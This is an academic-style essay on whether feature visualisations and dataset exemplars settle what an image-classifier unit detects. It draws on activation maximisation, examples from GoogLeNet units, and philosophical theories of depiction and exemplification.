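# Whether feature visualisations and dataset exemplars show determinately what a neural network unit detects

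## How images are used to explain network units

Feature visualisations and dataset exemplars are images that researchers use to explain what one small part of an artificial neural network responds to. A network that classifies pictures passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last one gives a score for every class, such as "volcano" or "bell pepper". Training sets the weights in these computations, but there are often millions of them, and it is almost impossible to learn what a particular part of the network does by reading them. Images seem much more informative. If a neuron halfway through the network gives its highest outputs for photographs of baseballs, researchers might call it a baseball detector. Machine-learning researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the photographs justify that name,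 and about whether such images have a definite meaning independent of the people who look at them.

The practice is modelled on neurophysiology. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its primary visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins its survey of the field with this experiment. Physiologists call such a cell an edge detector and the images that excite it its preferred stimuli. The methods in the survey find preferred stimuli for artificial neurons. Unlike a physiologist, an experimenter studying an artificial neuron can compute exactly how it responds to any image, and how that response would change if any single pixel changed.

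### Units and activations

A neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is its activation, a number that varies in size and is rarely just "on" or "off". Most of this research studies convolutional networks, in which neurons are grouped into channels. The neurons in a channel share the same weights and differ only in which part of the image their inputs come from. Researchers can study one neuron at one position or the whole channel. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) study whole channels, averaging the activations of all the neurons in each one.

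A third kind of unit is a direction. If each neuron in a layer is one axis of a space, the layer's response to an image is a point in that space, and a direction's activation is how far along it the point lies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that images for randomly chosen directions often look interpretable, though less often than images for single neurons. Here "unit" means a neuron, channel or direction, because the methods below need only a function *a* that gives an activation *a*(*x*) for every image *x*.

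### Two ways of choosing an image

The simpler way is to search. A researcher takes a collection of images *D*, the probing dataset, computes *a*(*x*) for each item, sorts the items and displays the *k* highest, very often nine. For *k* = 1 the procedure is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in D} a(x)$$

where "arg max" means the item at which the quantity is greatest. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) states the search in nearly this form and adds the step that follows it, visual inspection. One of its examples is a row of handwritten digits, nearly all of them 2s, under a caption that calls the unit sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". The search produced the row of digits and a person supplied the caption, including its "or".

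Nguyen and colleagues list problems with using dataset exemplars to explain a unit. The space of possible images is vast, so the dataset may lack the most informative ones. The top nine images may represent only one of several kinds of input that excite the unit. A photograph also contains many things at once, so if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that picture whether it responds to the bird or the branch.

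The alternative is to make an image for the purpose. This is activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009, and in its usual form it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

Here *x* ranges over every possible image of a given size, including images that no camera ever took. *R*(*x*) is a penalty, which researchers call a prior or regulariser: a number that is high for images of a kind they want to avoid, for instance images in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The weight *λ*, zero or greater, sets how much the penalty counts against the activation, and *x*\* is the image that comes out best on balance. Nobody can check every possible image, so the search goes by small steps:

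$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\left[\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right]$$

The starting image $x_0$ is usually random noise. At each step *t*, the derivatives give the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the activation or lower the penalty, and the step size *ε* sets how much the pixel changes. The network's weights stay fixed. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their images. The procedure can stop at an image that is better only than similar images, so the result is not necessarily the image that excites the unit most. With *λ* at zero, the result is usually unrecognisable noise, so published visualisations almost always use a prior.

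Activation maximisation and dataset search both maximise the same function *a*, but they differ in which images they consider. Olah and colleagues place them on one scale, with unconstrained optimisation at one end and dataset search at the other. The formula supports this, because activation maximisation becomes a search through *D* if *R* is zero for images in *D* and infinite for all others.

### Baseball or stripes

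Searching a dataset is easy and yields natural-looking pictures, so using synthetic images needs a justification. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates the things that cause a unit's response from things that merely accompany those causes. Their evidence is a figure showing dataset exemplars beside a synthetic image for each of four units in mixed4a, a middle layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet. The captions are "Baseball—or stripes?" (unit 6), "Animal faces—or snouts?" (unit 240), "Clouds—or fluffiness?" (unit 453) and "Buildings—or sky?" (unit 492). The exemplars suggest the first description in each caption, and the synthetic image suggests the second.

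A baseball has stitching, so photographs of baseballs are also photographs of a striped pattern. If those photographs excite unit 6 the most, the unit could be detecting either baseballs or stripes, and more photographs of baseballs won't show which. Gradient ascent keeps a change to the pixels only if it raises the activation or lowers the penalty, so if the roundness of the ball makes no difference to the unit, nothing in *a* pushes a round outline into the image. If the finished image contains stripes and no ball, then the stripes were enough to excite the unit, and the ball in the photographs may have been irrelevant.

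A single strongly activating image without a baseball refutes the claim that the unit needs a baseball, but it leaves open whether the unit responds to stripes of every width and colour, and whether a whole ball would raise the activation further. The word "stripes" also leaves out the pattern's particular curvature, spacing and contrast, any of which might be activating the unit. In the other three pairs, the two descriptions are hard to separate for different reasons. A snout is part of a face, so almost every picture of an animal's face supports both descriptions. Fluffiness is a property that clouds share with sheep. Buildings and sky are separate things that tend to appear in the same photograph, as the bird and the branch do, but it is easy to imagine a picture of one without the other.

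Photographs can also help to correct a misleading synthetic image. Olah and colleagues describe another unit in the same layer, number 143, for which simple optimisation produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges. From that image alone, one would infer that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, but all had a furry texture. Dataset exemplars broadly confirmed "fur". One was a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture were close to those of a dog's coat, which helped to correct the inference from the first synthetic image.

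Zimmermann and colleagues accept that some synthetic images look precise enough to distinguish a unit that detects eyes from one that detects whole dogs' faces. But they doubt the general claim that such images show what causes a unit to activate, because the prior used to generate an image may affect how faithfully it shows what excites the unit, and because knowing where a function reaches its maximum is not enough to know the function. When they asked people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation, synthetic images helped no more than dataset exemplars did.

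### Three questions in one

"What does the image show?" sounds like one question. Asked of an image that explains a unit, it is at least three, and they can have different answers:

- What does the image depict? This is its pictorial content. A photograph among the exemplars for unit 453 depicts clouds.
- What does a researcher use the image to say about the unit? She may hold up the photograph of clouds to make a claim about fluffiness, and someone who takes her to mean clouds has misunderstood her without misperceiving the picture.
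- What does the unit detect? This is its detector content, the property of inputs to which it responds, if there is such a property. The researcher may be wrong about it, however well she has chosen her picture and however clearly she has put her claim.

Writers on feature visualisation often move from one of these to another within a sentence. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a critical study of the method, collects examples from the literature. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues cautiously hoped that a maximally exciting pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". By 2018 Olah and colleagues were writing that feature visualisation "helps us answer what the network detects". Both statements are about the unit, and neither explains how a viewer gets from the look of a picture to a property that the unit detects.

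The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, written by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, draws on the philosophy of mind to distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. In a network, the vehicle might be a unit's activation, and its content might be dogs or, in the post's words, "just fluffy looking things". Explaining a unit with an image involves two vehicles, the image and the unit, each of which may have a content. The explanation succeeds only if the researcher's use of the image connects the image to the unit correctly.

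The answer to each of the three questions may or may not be determinate. Content is determinate when one candidate description fits it and the rival descriptions do not, for example "stripes" and not "baseball", or "snouts" and not "animal faces". Determinacy is relative to a list of candidates, so an image might settle the choice between baseballs and stripes but leave open whether the stripes have to be curved. Determinacy is also different from precision, since "fluffiness" is a vague word but may still be the right one of two. The answer to one question can be determinate even when the answer to another is not. A sharp photograph of a baseball depicts a baseball quite determinately but does not settle what unit 6 detects, and a unit might detect exactly one property that no single picture conveys to anybody. For some units there may be no single answer, as with unit 55 in layer mixed4e,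 for which Olah and colleagues obtained images of cats, foxes and cars.

### Content fixed by the image, or relative to a viewer

One position holds that an image gets its content from its own properties and its causal origin. A photograph depicts the ball that reflected light into the camera, even if nobody looks at the print. A synthetic image also has a causal origin, because the derivatives of the unit's activation shaped its pixels. The same procedure would have produced a different image if the network's weights had been different, but the result does not depend on who looks at it. On this view, viewers can be right or wrong about what the image shows, and a person who saw only dogs' heads in the first image for unit 143 missed part of its content. The claim that optimisation isolates causes fits this position best, since it treats the stripes in the image as a trace of the unit.

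On the rival position, an image's content depends on what its interpreter can recognise. A recognitional ability is the ability to identify a kind of thing on seeing it or a picture of it, and people differ in which ones they have. Someone who has never seen a baseball will see a white sphere with red seams in the exemplars for unit 6. The causal origin of the photograph does not show that he is wrong, because the sphere, the leather, the seams and the ball were all in front of the camera. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, makes a related argument about networks. He holds that their internal states may have no equivalent among human concepts, so any recognisable picture of them translates them into human terms, and he counts the prior as part of that translation.

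An essay by the project Explainable Intelligent Systems observes that researchers keep a change to how they generate images if it makes the images more intelligible to them and drop it if it does not, so human recognition influences the images before any reader sees them. The essay concludes that such images do not verify hypotheses about units. Someone who thinks a unit's content is fixed can accept this point about evidence, since choosing a lens for its sharpness does not make the content of a photograph depend on the photographer. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because one can check a lens by looking at the object directly, whereas with a unit there are only more activations to check against.

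The positions differ over unrecognisable images. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture that they optimised, without a prior, for the "bell pepper" output of the network CaffeNet. It looks like noise to people, but the network classifies it as a bell pepper. If an image's origin fixes its content, this picture carries information about the unit just as a recognisable one does, even though people cannot read it. If content requires a viewer who can recognise something, the picture depicts nothing, although it strongly activates the unit. Intermediate views are also possible, on which an image's origin rules out some descriptions and its viewers' abilities determine which of the rest applies.

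Both sides can agree on a unit's activation for an image, *a*(*x*), because it follows from the weights and the pixels by arithmetic and does not depend on the viewer. The same is true of the ranking of a dataset by activation. People choose the dataset, the prior and the value of *λ*, and those choices determine which images turn up, but not the activation for a given image. The dispute is over the inference from "this image gives a high value" to "this unit detects stripes". Many descriptions are true of any one image, and the activation value alone does not specify which of them the unit detects.

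Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of that step. Theories of depiction, facts about how an image was made, and experiments that record what viewers recognise in it bear on what the image depicts. Philosophical work on examples bears on what a researcher can use an image to say, because an example has many properties and refers to only some of them. Experiments can test whether an audience picks out the intended ones. Viewers' readings are at best indirect evidence of what a unit detects. The relevant material on that question is an account of what makes something a detector of one property rather than another, proofs and measurements of how far a unit's highest activations constrain the rest, and studies of single units that compare the images with the network's weights and with its responses to deliberately altered inputs.

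## Philosophical theories of what a picture depicts

Theories of depiction are attempts to explain what makes something a picture of one thing and not another. Philosophers developed them for paintings, drawings and photographs, and disagree about how much depiction depends on the picture itself, its history and its viewers. An invented example, modelled on the images for unit 143, can illustrate what each theory implies for feature visualisations. Suppose researchers maximise a unit's activation and get a synthetic image in which some viewers see a dog's snout and others see only fur. Nobody intended the image to show a snout, and it is not a photograph of a dog. Since a dog's snout has fur, both groups can agree that the image depicts fur, and they disagree only about whether it also depicts a snout.

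### Resemblance and symbol systems

The oldest theory is that pictures depict things by resembling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) traces it to Plato. In its crudest form, the theory says that A depicts B if and only if A appreciably resembles B. Nelson Goodman attacked this formula in *Languages of Art* (1968). Resemblance is symmetric, so the Duke of Wellington resembles Goya's portrait of him as much as it resembles him, but he does not depict the portrait. A painting also resembles a good copy of itself more closely than it resembles its subject, but does not depict the copy. Defenders reply that they use resemblance to explain what makes a representation pictorial, and that something else can explain why it represents anything at all.

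Hyman (2015) defends a restricted theory of this kind. He thinks that his predecessors confused a picture's reference, the individual it portrays, with its sense, the way it presents things, and that resemblance explains only the sense. Kramskoy painted Tolstoy with dark hair and a black smock and Repin painted him with grey hair and a white one, so their portraits share a reference but differ in sense. Hyman relies mainly on occlusion shape, the flat cross-section of the cone of light that runs from an object to a point of view. A round coin seen at an angle, for example, has an elliptical occlusion shape. He holds that a region of a picture's surface has exactly the occlusion shape of the object it depicts, relative to the picture's implicit point of view, and he adds a companion principle for colour. Viewers play no part in this relation, but they matter to the question of what kind of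 thing has that shape. Cutting a silhouette fixes its outline, and a spectator's ability to recognise cats lets her see a cat in it.

On this theory, the synthetic image might present a dark oval surrounded by pale strands, whoever looks at it. That would fit a snout and a shadow in a thick coat equally well. It isn't clear that the theory applies, because it requires an implicit point of view and activation maximisation doesn't supply one. Catharine Abell's rival resemblance theory doesn't settle what the image depicts either, because she counts only resemblances that the maker intended viewers to notice, and here no maker had such an intention.

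Goodman explained depiction by convention rather than resemblance. He held that a picture refers to its object as a name refers to its bearer, under the rules of a symbol system, and that we can study what it refers to without asking what its maker was thinking. Pictorial systems differ from languages in being dense (between any two pictures there is a third) and relatively replete (many properties of a picture count, down to the thickness of a line). The system fixes a picture's content, so a viewer has to know the system to understand the picture. A picture can also represent without referring to anything. Pegasus doesn't exist, so to say that Rubens's painting represents Pegasus is, on Goodman's analysis, to say what class of picture it belongs to.

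Goodman's theory looks promising for an image that nobody intended as a depiction and that was not made from any particular dog, but he never stated a single rule connecting pictures with what they refer to. People might read synthetic images as they read photographs, in which case the dark oval is a nose and the image depicts a snout. Researchers who have looked at hundreds of these images might instead adopt rules that ignore stray shapes and count only texture, in which case the image depicts only fur. Its content is determinate once we choose the rules, but the pixels do not determine that choice.

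There are also limits to what a convention can make a picture depict. Flint Schier and Richard Wollheim objected that anyone who can understand a picture of a cat and knows what dogs look like can understand a picture of a dog, whereas knowing that "chat" is French for cat doesn't help anyone understand "chien". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that guitar tablature is conventional, yet readers can interpret new instances without new rules, so the argument doesn't refute every conventional theory. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics doubts that applying a pictorial code to an abstract painting by Barnett Newman would make anyone see it as a portrait of a woman, and this objection seems harder to answer. Researchers likewise couldn't turn the unrecognisable "bell pepper" image into a picture of a pepper simply by agreeing to call it one.

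John Kulvicki, who keeps much of Goodman's theory, distinguishes two layers of a picture's content. Its bare-bones content is an abstract pattern of shape and colour, which many different scenes could share. Its fleshed-out content is what an ordinary description mentions, such as a horse or a man, and depends on which kinds of thing a viewer can recognise by shape and colour. The people looking at the synthetic image can agree about its bare-bones content and still disagree about whether its fleshed-out content includes a snout. Hyman draws a similar distinction despite taking the opposite side on resemblance, which is some reason to take the distinction seriously.

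### Seeing-in and recognition

Wollheim's theory starts from an experience he called seeing-in, in which a viewer is visually aware of a marked surface and at the same time discerns something in it, standing out in front of something else or receding behind it. Stains can also produce this experience, and Leonardo advised looking for landscapes and battles in those on old walls. Since a stain does not depict a battle, Wollheim added a standard of correctness, which selects the right perception of a picture from the possible ones. *Seeing-as, seeing-in, and pictorial representation* (2015, first published in 1980) derives this standard from the intention of the picture's maker. For example, some art historians saw a dog asleep at the feet of a saint in a sixteenth-century engraving, but the correct perception is of a lamb because that is what the engraver intended. Intention alone is not enough,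 because if even a fully informed and competent spectator could not see a lamb in the marks, no perception of them would be correct and they would represent nothing.

Viewers can see a snout or fur in the synthetic image, but no intention makes either perception correct, so on Wollheim's theory it depicts neither and has the same status as the stained wall. Terrone, in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, would call it an image but not a picture. In his sense, an image only gives viewers the experience of a three-dimensional scene, as a Rorschach blot does, while a picture also has a standard for how to understand the scene.

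Intention may be the wrong standard even for paintings. A speaker's words can mean something other than what she meant by them, and presumably a painter's marks can too. Arienti (2018), in *Some Concerns with Experientialism about Depiction*, raises a related problem for theories based on the viewer's experience. These theories rely on background knowledge to pick out a picture's subject, but he argues that they cannot explain what makes one piece of information more suitable than another. Two viewers of a synthetic image could both rely on relevant truths and still see different things. One who knows that the network trained on photographs of dogs may be inclined to see a snout, while one who knows that networks often respond to texture may be inclined to see fur.

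Recognition theories replace the special experience with an ordinary ability. In *Deeper into Pictures* (1986) Schier argued that a picture of an object O is a symbol that "can trigger the interpreter's O-recognising abilities". People use the same abilities when they see the object itself, which would explain why someone who has understood one picture in a style can understand others without further instruction. Dominic Lopes developed the idea in *Understanding Pictures* (1996), adding that every picture is committed about some properties of its subject in a way that makes it non-committal about others. A picture of a bearded man is committed about the beard and therefore non-committal about whether there is a dimple underneath. This distinction describes the disagreement about the synthetic image more exactly. Viewers who see a snout take the image to be committed about which part of the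 dog it depicts, while viewers who see only fur take it to be non-committal.

The image triggers one recognitional ability in some people and a different one in others, so the fact that it triggers an ability does not determine who is right. Lopes therefore also needs a standard of correctness, and he bases it on the source of the information in the picture. On his account, a viewer understands a picture only if she correctly identifies that source. Critics object that recognition theories do not explain why certain marks trigger recognition. This gap has practical consequences for synthetic images, because a prior that favours natural-looking images may have supplied the features that people recognise.

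### A standard for synthetic images

The most useful test is a compromise between Wollheim and Lopes. In *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, Newall (2011) argues that the maker's intention sets the standard for paintings and drawings, while whatever was in front of the camera sets it for photographs. A snapshot therefore depicts a relative whose head got into the frame, even if the photographer never meant to include him. Newall derives both standards from the rule that a picture depicts only what its method of manufacture can reliably convey about its subject.

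Newall applies this rule to Rembrandt's *Bathsheba*. Some medical researchers have diagnosed breast cancer in Rembrandt's model, Hendrickje Stoffels, from the shape of her left breast in the painting. Newall holds that if she had cancer, a photograph of her would have depicted the tumour, but the painting depicts only a shape that happens to be typical of cancer, because painting does not reliably convey what the painter did not intend.

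This rule is harder to apply to computer-generated images. Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, argues that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to any theory on which depiction requires the maker's intention. He considers dropping the requirement, looking for a different role for intention, and accepting that such images depict nothing, but finds none of these satisfactory. *Deepfakes and depiction* (2023), however, argues that the creators of deepfakes have about as much control over the result as people who draw or paint, so their intentions set the standard. This argument does not easily apply to feature visualisation, because a researcher chooses the unit and the prior but is trying to find out whether a snout appears.

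The optimisation target is an obvious candidate for the standard. The image depends on the unit's weights somewhat as a photograph depends on the object in front of the camera, so perhaps it depicts whatever the unit detects. But then we would have to know what the unit detects before we could know what the image depicts, so we could not use the fact that it depicts fur as evidence that the unit detects fur. Feature visualisations may also lack the reliability that Newall requires. *Don't trust your eyes* describes circuits that make them show arbitrary patterns unconnected with how the network normally processes natural images. One could argue instead that the images depict what units detect because the method's designers intended them to. Robert Hopkins makes a similar argument about photographs, appealing to the intentions of the camera's designer. Newall replies that we would understand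 accidental photographs the same way even if Daguerre, who patented an early photographic process, had intended something else.

The training data does not seem to settle whether the synthetic image depicts snouts or fur either. Newall observes that a painter who works without a model relies on his ability to recognise a property, which he owes to having seen things with that property. A similar causal chain runs from the dogs in the training photographs, through the weights, to the synthetic image. But those dogs had both snouts and fur, so the chain leads back to both. An image also does not always depict its source. Michelangelo's preparatory drawings for the Libyan Sibyl on the Sistine ceiling depict a male model, but it would be absurd to say that the fresco depicts him.

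The remaining possibility is that the researcher's use of the image determines what it depicts. Newall imagines a society in which photographers take pictures at random and file them by what they look like. When one of them wants to depict something, he takes a photograph from the right file and gives it a title, and it becomes a picture of that thing. Newall thinks no real community would do this, because the photographs would lose their value as documents. But a researcher who picks one of several synthetic images and captions it "fur" is doing something quite similar.

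He also imagines a community that decides by popular vote what each painting depicts. Terrone thinks something like this does happen when evidence of the maker's intentions is lost. Historians then negotiate a standard from the remaining evidence and can revise it later. *Triangulating Depiction* (Marchetti, 2026) likewise treats pictures as cultural products, grounded in norms and conventions as well as in their makers' intentions.

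Of these candidates, how an image is used seems to me the best for settling what a synthetic image depicts, since it can determine whether the image depicts a snout or fur before we know what the unit detects. It is also the least informative about the unit. The caption "fur" states a hypothesis about what the unit detects, and if the image depicts fur only because of the caption, the fact that it depicts fur cannot support that hypothesis.

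### Photographs of one thing that say another

By Newall's standard, the photograph of a spoon among the exemplars for unit 143 would depict a spoon even if every viewer took it for part of a dog. Terrone takes two similar cases from Susan Sontag. Edward Weston's *Cabbage Leaf* looks like hanging folds of cloth, and Harold Edgerton's photograph of a splash of milk looks like a coronet. If a unit responded to folds, Weston's photograph might rank high among its exemplars, and it would matter little that the photograph depicts a cabbage.

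So the photograph has a determinate subject, the spoon, but researchers use it to explain the unit's response to fur. Terrone's theory can explain part of this difference. He argues that a picture can have standards of correctness for an individual, a kind, certain features, or the place and time of the scene, but need not have all of them. The illustrations in a bird book, for example, convey what a species looks like, and the identity of the particular bird doesn't matter. A researcher who uses the spoon photograph to explain a response to fur disregards even the kind "spoon" and considers only a colour and a texture. She is then using the photograph as a sample of properties that it displays, and theories of depiction no longer explain how it works. A synthetic image might work in the same way, conveying "fur" even if it strictly depicts nothing.

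### Relative to viewers and still determinate

An image can have definite content even if that content depends on what viewers recognise. A coin's occlusion shape is relative to a point of view, but from any given point it is a definite ellipse, and Hyman insists that the facts about it belong to optics, not psychology. Colour is a closer comparison, because some philosophers hold that for a surface to be red is for it to look red to normal human viewers in ordinary light. On that theory, a ripe tomato is still definitely red, even though its colour depends on a class of viewers. A colour-blind person who cannot tell red from green is not a counterexample, because the definition refers only to normal viewers.

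One can define pictorial content in the same way. An image depicts a snout for a class of viewers if, under specified conditions, they recognise a snout in it and not a rival subject. The example might then depict a snout quite determinately for people familiar with dogs, but only hair for people who have never seen an animal with a muzzle. These claims are consistent, just as the coin can have an elliptical occlusion shape from the chair and a circular one from directly above. Experiments would have to determine whether real images have such stable content. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found at least some regularity: participants who had looked at synthetic images picked the more strongly activating of two further images well above chance.

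Persistent disagreement among competent viewers would defeat the proposal. Suppose half of the people who know dogs well see a snout, the other half deny that there is one, and further looking under the same conditions changes nobody's mind. The class then has no common response that could determine what the image depicts. Dividing the class into people who see snouts and people who see fur would make every reading correct by definition. The test for membership therefore has to be independent of the disputed image. For example, it could require people to tell snouts from other parts of a dog in ordinary photographs.

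People who disagree about what a picture depicts may also still agree on a coarser description. Terrone discusses a long dispute about Van Gogh's painting of shoes. Heidegger took them for a peasant's, Schapiro argued that they were the artist's own town shoes, and Derrida doubted that they were even a pair, but all three accepted that they were shoes. Similarly, viewers might never agree whether an image shows a snout or a flank, yet agree that it shows fur. Its content would then be determinate between fur and feathers, but not between a snout and a flank. The duck-rabbit drawing is different, because competent viewers agree that both animals can be seen in it. Without some further standard, their agreement does not single out either animal as what the drawing depicts.

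A unit could also respond to a property that nobody can recognise. Suppose it responds to a statistical relation between neighbouring pixels that holds in pictures of fur but can also hold in what looks to people like noise. All competent viewers see fur in the synthetic image, so it determinately depicts fur for them, but the unit does not detect fur. Adding more human viewers, or better-trained ones, won't help if none of them can see the relation. Another network might detect it, and one could define the image's content relative to that network, but people would be no closer to understanding the unit by looking.

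### Technical metapictures

Offert and Bell (2020) develop Offert's earlier argument that recognisable images translate a network's states into human terms. They propose that feature visualisations are "technical metapictures", images about how a machine sees, adapting the theorist W. J. T. Mitchell's term for pictures about pictures. They compare feature visualisations to illustrations and deny that they are traces of the network in the way that photographs are traces of a scene. They argue that the priors that make the images recognisable also take them further from the network's own way of representing the world. Interpretation therefore begins in the software, before anyone looks, and must continue in a viewer, because on Mitchell's account a metapicture can reveal something about seeing only to somebody who sees it.

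One of Offert and Bell's own examples both supports and limits the idea. They generated an image for the "sunglass" output of the classifier InceptionV3 and saw reflected landscapes in it. Many of the training photographs turned out to be close-ups of sunglasses with the surroundings mirrored in the lenses, so the reflections did correspond to something in the data. But Offert and Bell had at first taken the landscapes for deserts, and after checking the photographs they concluded that the deserts were an illusion they had contributed themselves. This suggests that a viewer's interpretation of such an image can be wrong about something other than the image.

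A synthetic image excites its unit whether or not anyone looks at it. This is a good reason to doubt that the image's whole connection with the unit depends on interpretation, but it doesn't show that the image depicts anything without a viewer. Something can excite a unit without depicting anything, just as a drug can make a nerve cell fire without being a picture.

Offert and Bell also claim more than their proposal needs. They cite Thomas Nagel's argument that no set of facts about a creature would let an outsider reconstruct what its experience is like, and they call the difference between human and machine perspectives irreconcilable. Nagel was writing about creatures that have experiences, and feature visualisations give no reason to think that a network has any. Feature visualisations need a viewer because they are pictures, and they would need one even if the network had no perspective.

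### What these arguments can establish about a unit

Conceptual work can show that a disagreement is about something other than what the people involved think. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies the distinction between vehicle and content to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a component of a model and for a property of its input. Similarly, if one researcher reads a picture as "snout" and another reads it as "fur", they may still expect the same activations for every photograph they could test. In that case they disagree only about how to read the picture, and they could settle the argument by choosing a standard of correctness, without learning more about the network.

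If one researcher says a unit detects fur, another says it detects snouts, and they expect different activations, no theory of depiction can decide between them. They could run the network on photographs of a furry blanket and of a hairless dog's snout, matched as closely as possible in lighting and size. If the blanket excited the unit strongly and the snout hardly at all, that would be evidence against "snout" as a description of the unit, even if everybody saw a snout in the synthetic image. Wollheim, Goodman and Lopes could all accept this result without revising their theories.

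## What an example shows about the thing it is an example of

When researchers use the spoon photograph as a sample of a colour and a texture, they rely on the relation Goodman called exemplification. It differs from depiction, because a scrap of cloth or a dab of paint can exemplify a property without depicting anything.

### Having a property and referring to it

Goodman, in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), explains the idea with a story about Mrs Tricias, who chooses upholstery material from a book of swatches. She orders enough for a sofa and a chair, and insists that it be exactly like the sample. The shop delivers several hundred pieces measuring two inches by three, with zigzag edges. Later she picks out a chocolate cupcake at a bakery and orders enough for fifty guests, but receives one huge cake. The swatch was a sample of its colour and texture but not of its size or shape. The cupcake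 was a sample of its size and shape too, though not of the day it was baked.

Nothing in the swatch distinguishes the properties it is a sample of from its other properties. If someone asks what an upholsterer's sample is and we show her the same swatch, it is also a sample of its size and shape. Goodman concludes that the sampled properties vary with circumstances. He compares being a sample of a property to being his friend, since his friends share no distinguishing quality except their friendship with him.

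In *Making Manifest*, the philosopher Elgin (2011) says that to exemplify a property, an example must both have the property and refer to it. Seersucker cannot exemplify herringbone tweed because it isn't herringbone tweed. A plant in the woods has all the features of poison ivy before a naturalist points it out, but it exemplifies them only afterwards. The property doesn't have to be conspicuous. During a safety inspection, a noisy manufacturing process may exemplify a barely detectable vulnerability to sabotage.

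Anyone interpreting an example therefore has to work out which of its properties are relevant and how specifically to take them. Elgin points out that one swatch might exemplify herringbone as opposed to houndstooth, or a particular brown and blue herringbone with tightly packed lines. The word "stripes" leaves open the same kind of question about unit 6.

Exemplified properties need not have names. A choreographer can show dancers a movement too fine-grained to describe. Similarly, one advantage of explaining units with images is that if a unit responds to a pattern for which no language has a word, an image could exemplify the pattern even though no caption could state it.

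Under the first condition, a photograph of a baseball can exemplify being a baseball-picture, to adapt a phrase of Goodman's, or having the arrangement of colours typical of such pictures. It cannot exemplify being a baseball, because it is not one. But a unit's inputs are images, so properties of images are the right kind for explaining it. A synthetic image can be a good example without looking like a photograph because, as Elgin says of scientific models, an example can differ from its referent in any respect that it does not exemplify.

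### Samples and exemplars

In *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, Mann (2024) applies Elgin's theory to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable. She asks what an image must be like to help someone understand why a classifier assigns certain pictures to a class such as "robin".

Her account has five parts. The image must instantiate the relevant features, such as pixels corresponding to a reddish breast and face. It must also refer to the class. A photograph of a robin in a birch tree may serve as an example of "birch", and then it is not an example of "robin", even though it shows one. The image typifies, meaning that it points beyond itself to all and only the images that share the exemplified features. It is selective, because highlighting the breast involves playing down the pose. Finally, it needs interpretation. A viewer has to recognise which features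 the image exemplifies, and whether the images that share them are all the robin images, the typical ones or only a minority.

Following Elgin, Mann sorts an example's features into three groups: exemplified, scaffolding and inert. A picture of a robin in a field guide exemplifies the bird's red breast. The small arrow pointing to the breast is a scaffolding feature, which directs the reader's attention but isn't something to expect on real robins. The typeface of the caption is an inert feature, which plays no part in what the picture shows about robins. Misinterpretation often means mistaking an inert feature for an exemplified one. A reader would make this mistake if she concluded from the picture that robins are flat.

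Anything that reduces this risk is stage setting. An ornithologist can name the important features, show a red-breasted flycatcher beside the robin for contrast, or pick a typical bird in which the features are easy to see. She can also make an example with few other features. A paint company's sample card, for instance, has hardly any noticeable property except its shade, and customers already know how to use one.

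Mann calls examples that are easy to misinterpret "samples". She reserves "exemplars" for examples that someone has designed or chosen for a particular context, with enough stage setting to make misinterpretation unlikely. Elgin uses "exemplar" more broadly, for anything that exemplifies. The "dataset exemplars" of machine learning are samples in Mann's sense. Samples and exemplars differ in degree, as a cluttered snapshot of a bird differs from a field guide's drawing.

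Mann thinks that dataset exemplars probably instantiate features the classifier uses, but that they also instantiate many others and give viewers little help in telling which ones matter. People who see nine pictures of robins will assume that the bird matters, but the model may be responding to backgrounds or watermarks. She rates activation maximisation higher because it mostly leaves out features that make no difference to the classifier. But she adds that with few constraints it produces distorted fragments of several objects, which are hard to relate to real ones, and that stronger constraints bring correlated features back into the image.

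That last point is more damaging than Mann suggests. Omitting irrelevant features helps a viewer only if she can assume that the remaining features are all relevant. If a prior has supplied some of those features, the image again contains inert features, and they look just like the exemplified ones.

Mann considers the objection that classifiers use abstract features, which no image can show. A network may represent robins without representing any particular size or posture, but every picture of a robin shows a particular size and posture. Mann replies that a picture can exemplify an abstract feature even though it has other features too, just as an ornithologist can show what a beak is with a beak at a particular angle. This reply works when viewers know to disregard the angle, but with a hidden unit, they may be trying to find out whether the angle matters.

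Another objection is that the features may be too foreign for people to understand. Adversarial examples suggest this, since a change that people cannot see may lead a network to classify an image differently. Mann responds by citing a 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone, in which people correctly predicted how a model would classify such images, and work by Bau and colleagues that matched units to concepts such as "snow" and "oven". She thinks it is too early to call classifiers hopelessly opaque, and adds that if their features are unintelligible, other kinds of explanation will probably fail too. But Zhou and Firestone's participants chose from a restricted number of categories, which already gave them a good deal of context for interpreting the images.

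### From a class to a hidden unit

Mann's analysis is about classes, and she takes reference for granted because a label such as "robin" fixes it. For a unit in the middle of the network, a label such as "mixed4a, unit 143" also fixes which unit the images are about, but it doesn't indicate what the unit detects. Viewers therefore have to use the images both to come up with candidates and to choose between them. The label does have the small advantage of not giving viewers mistaken expectations.

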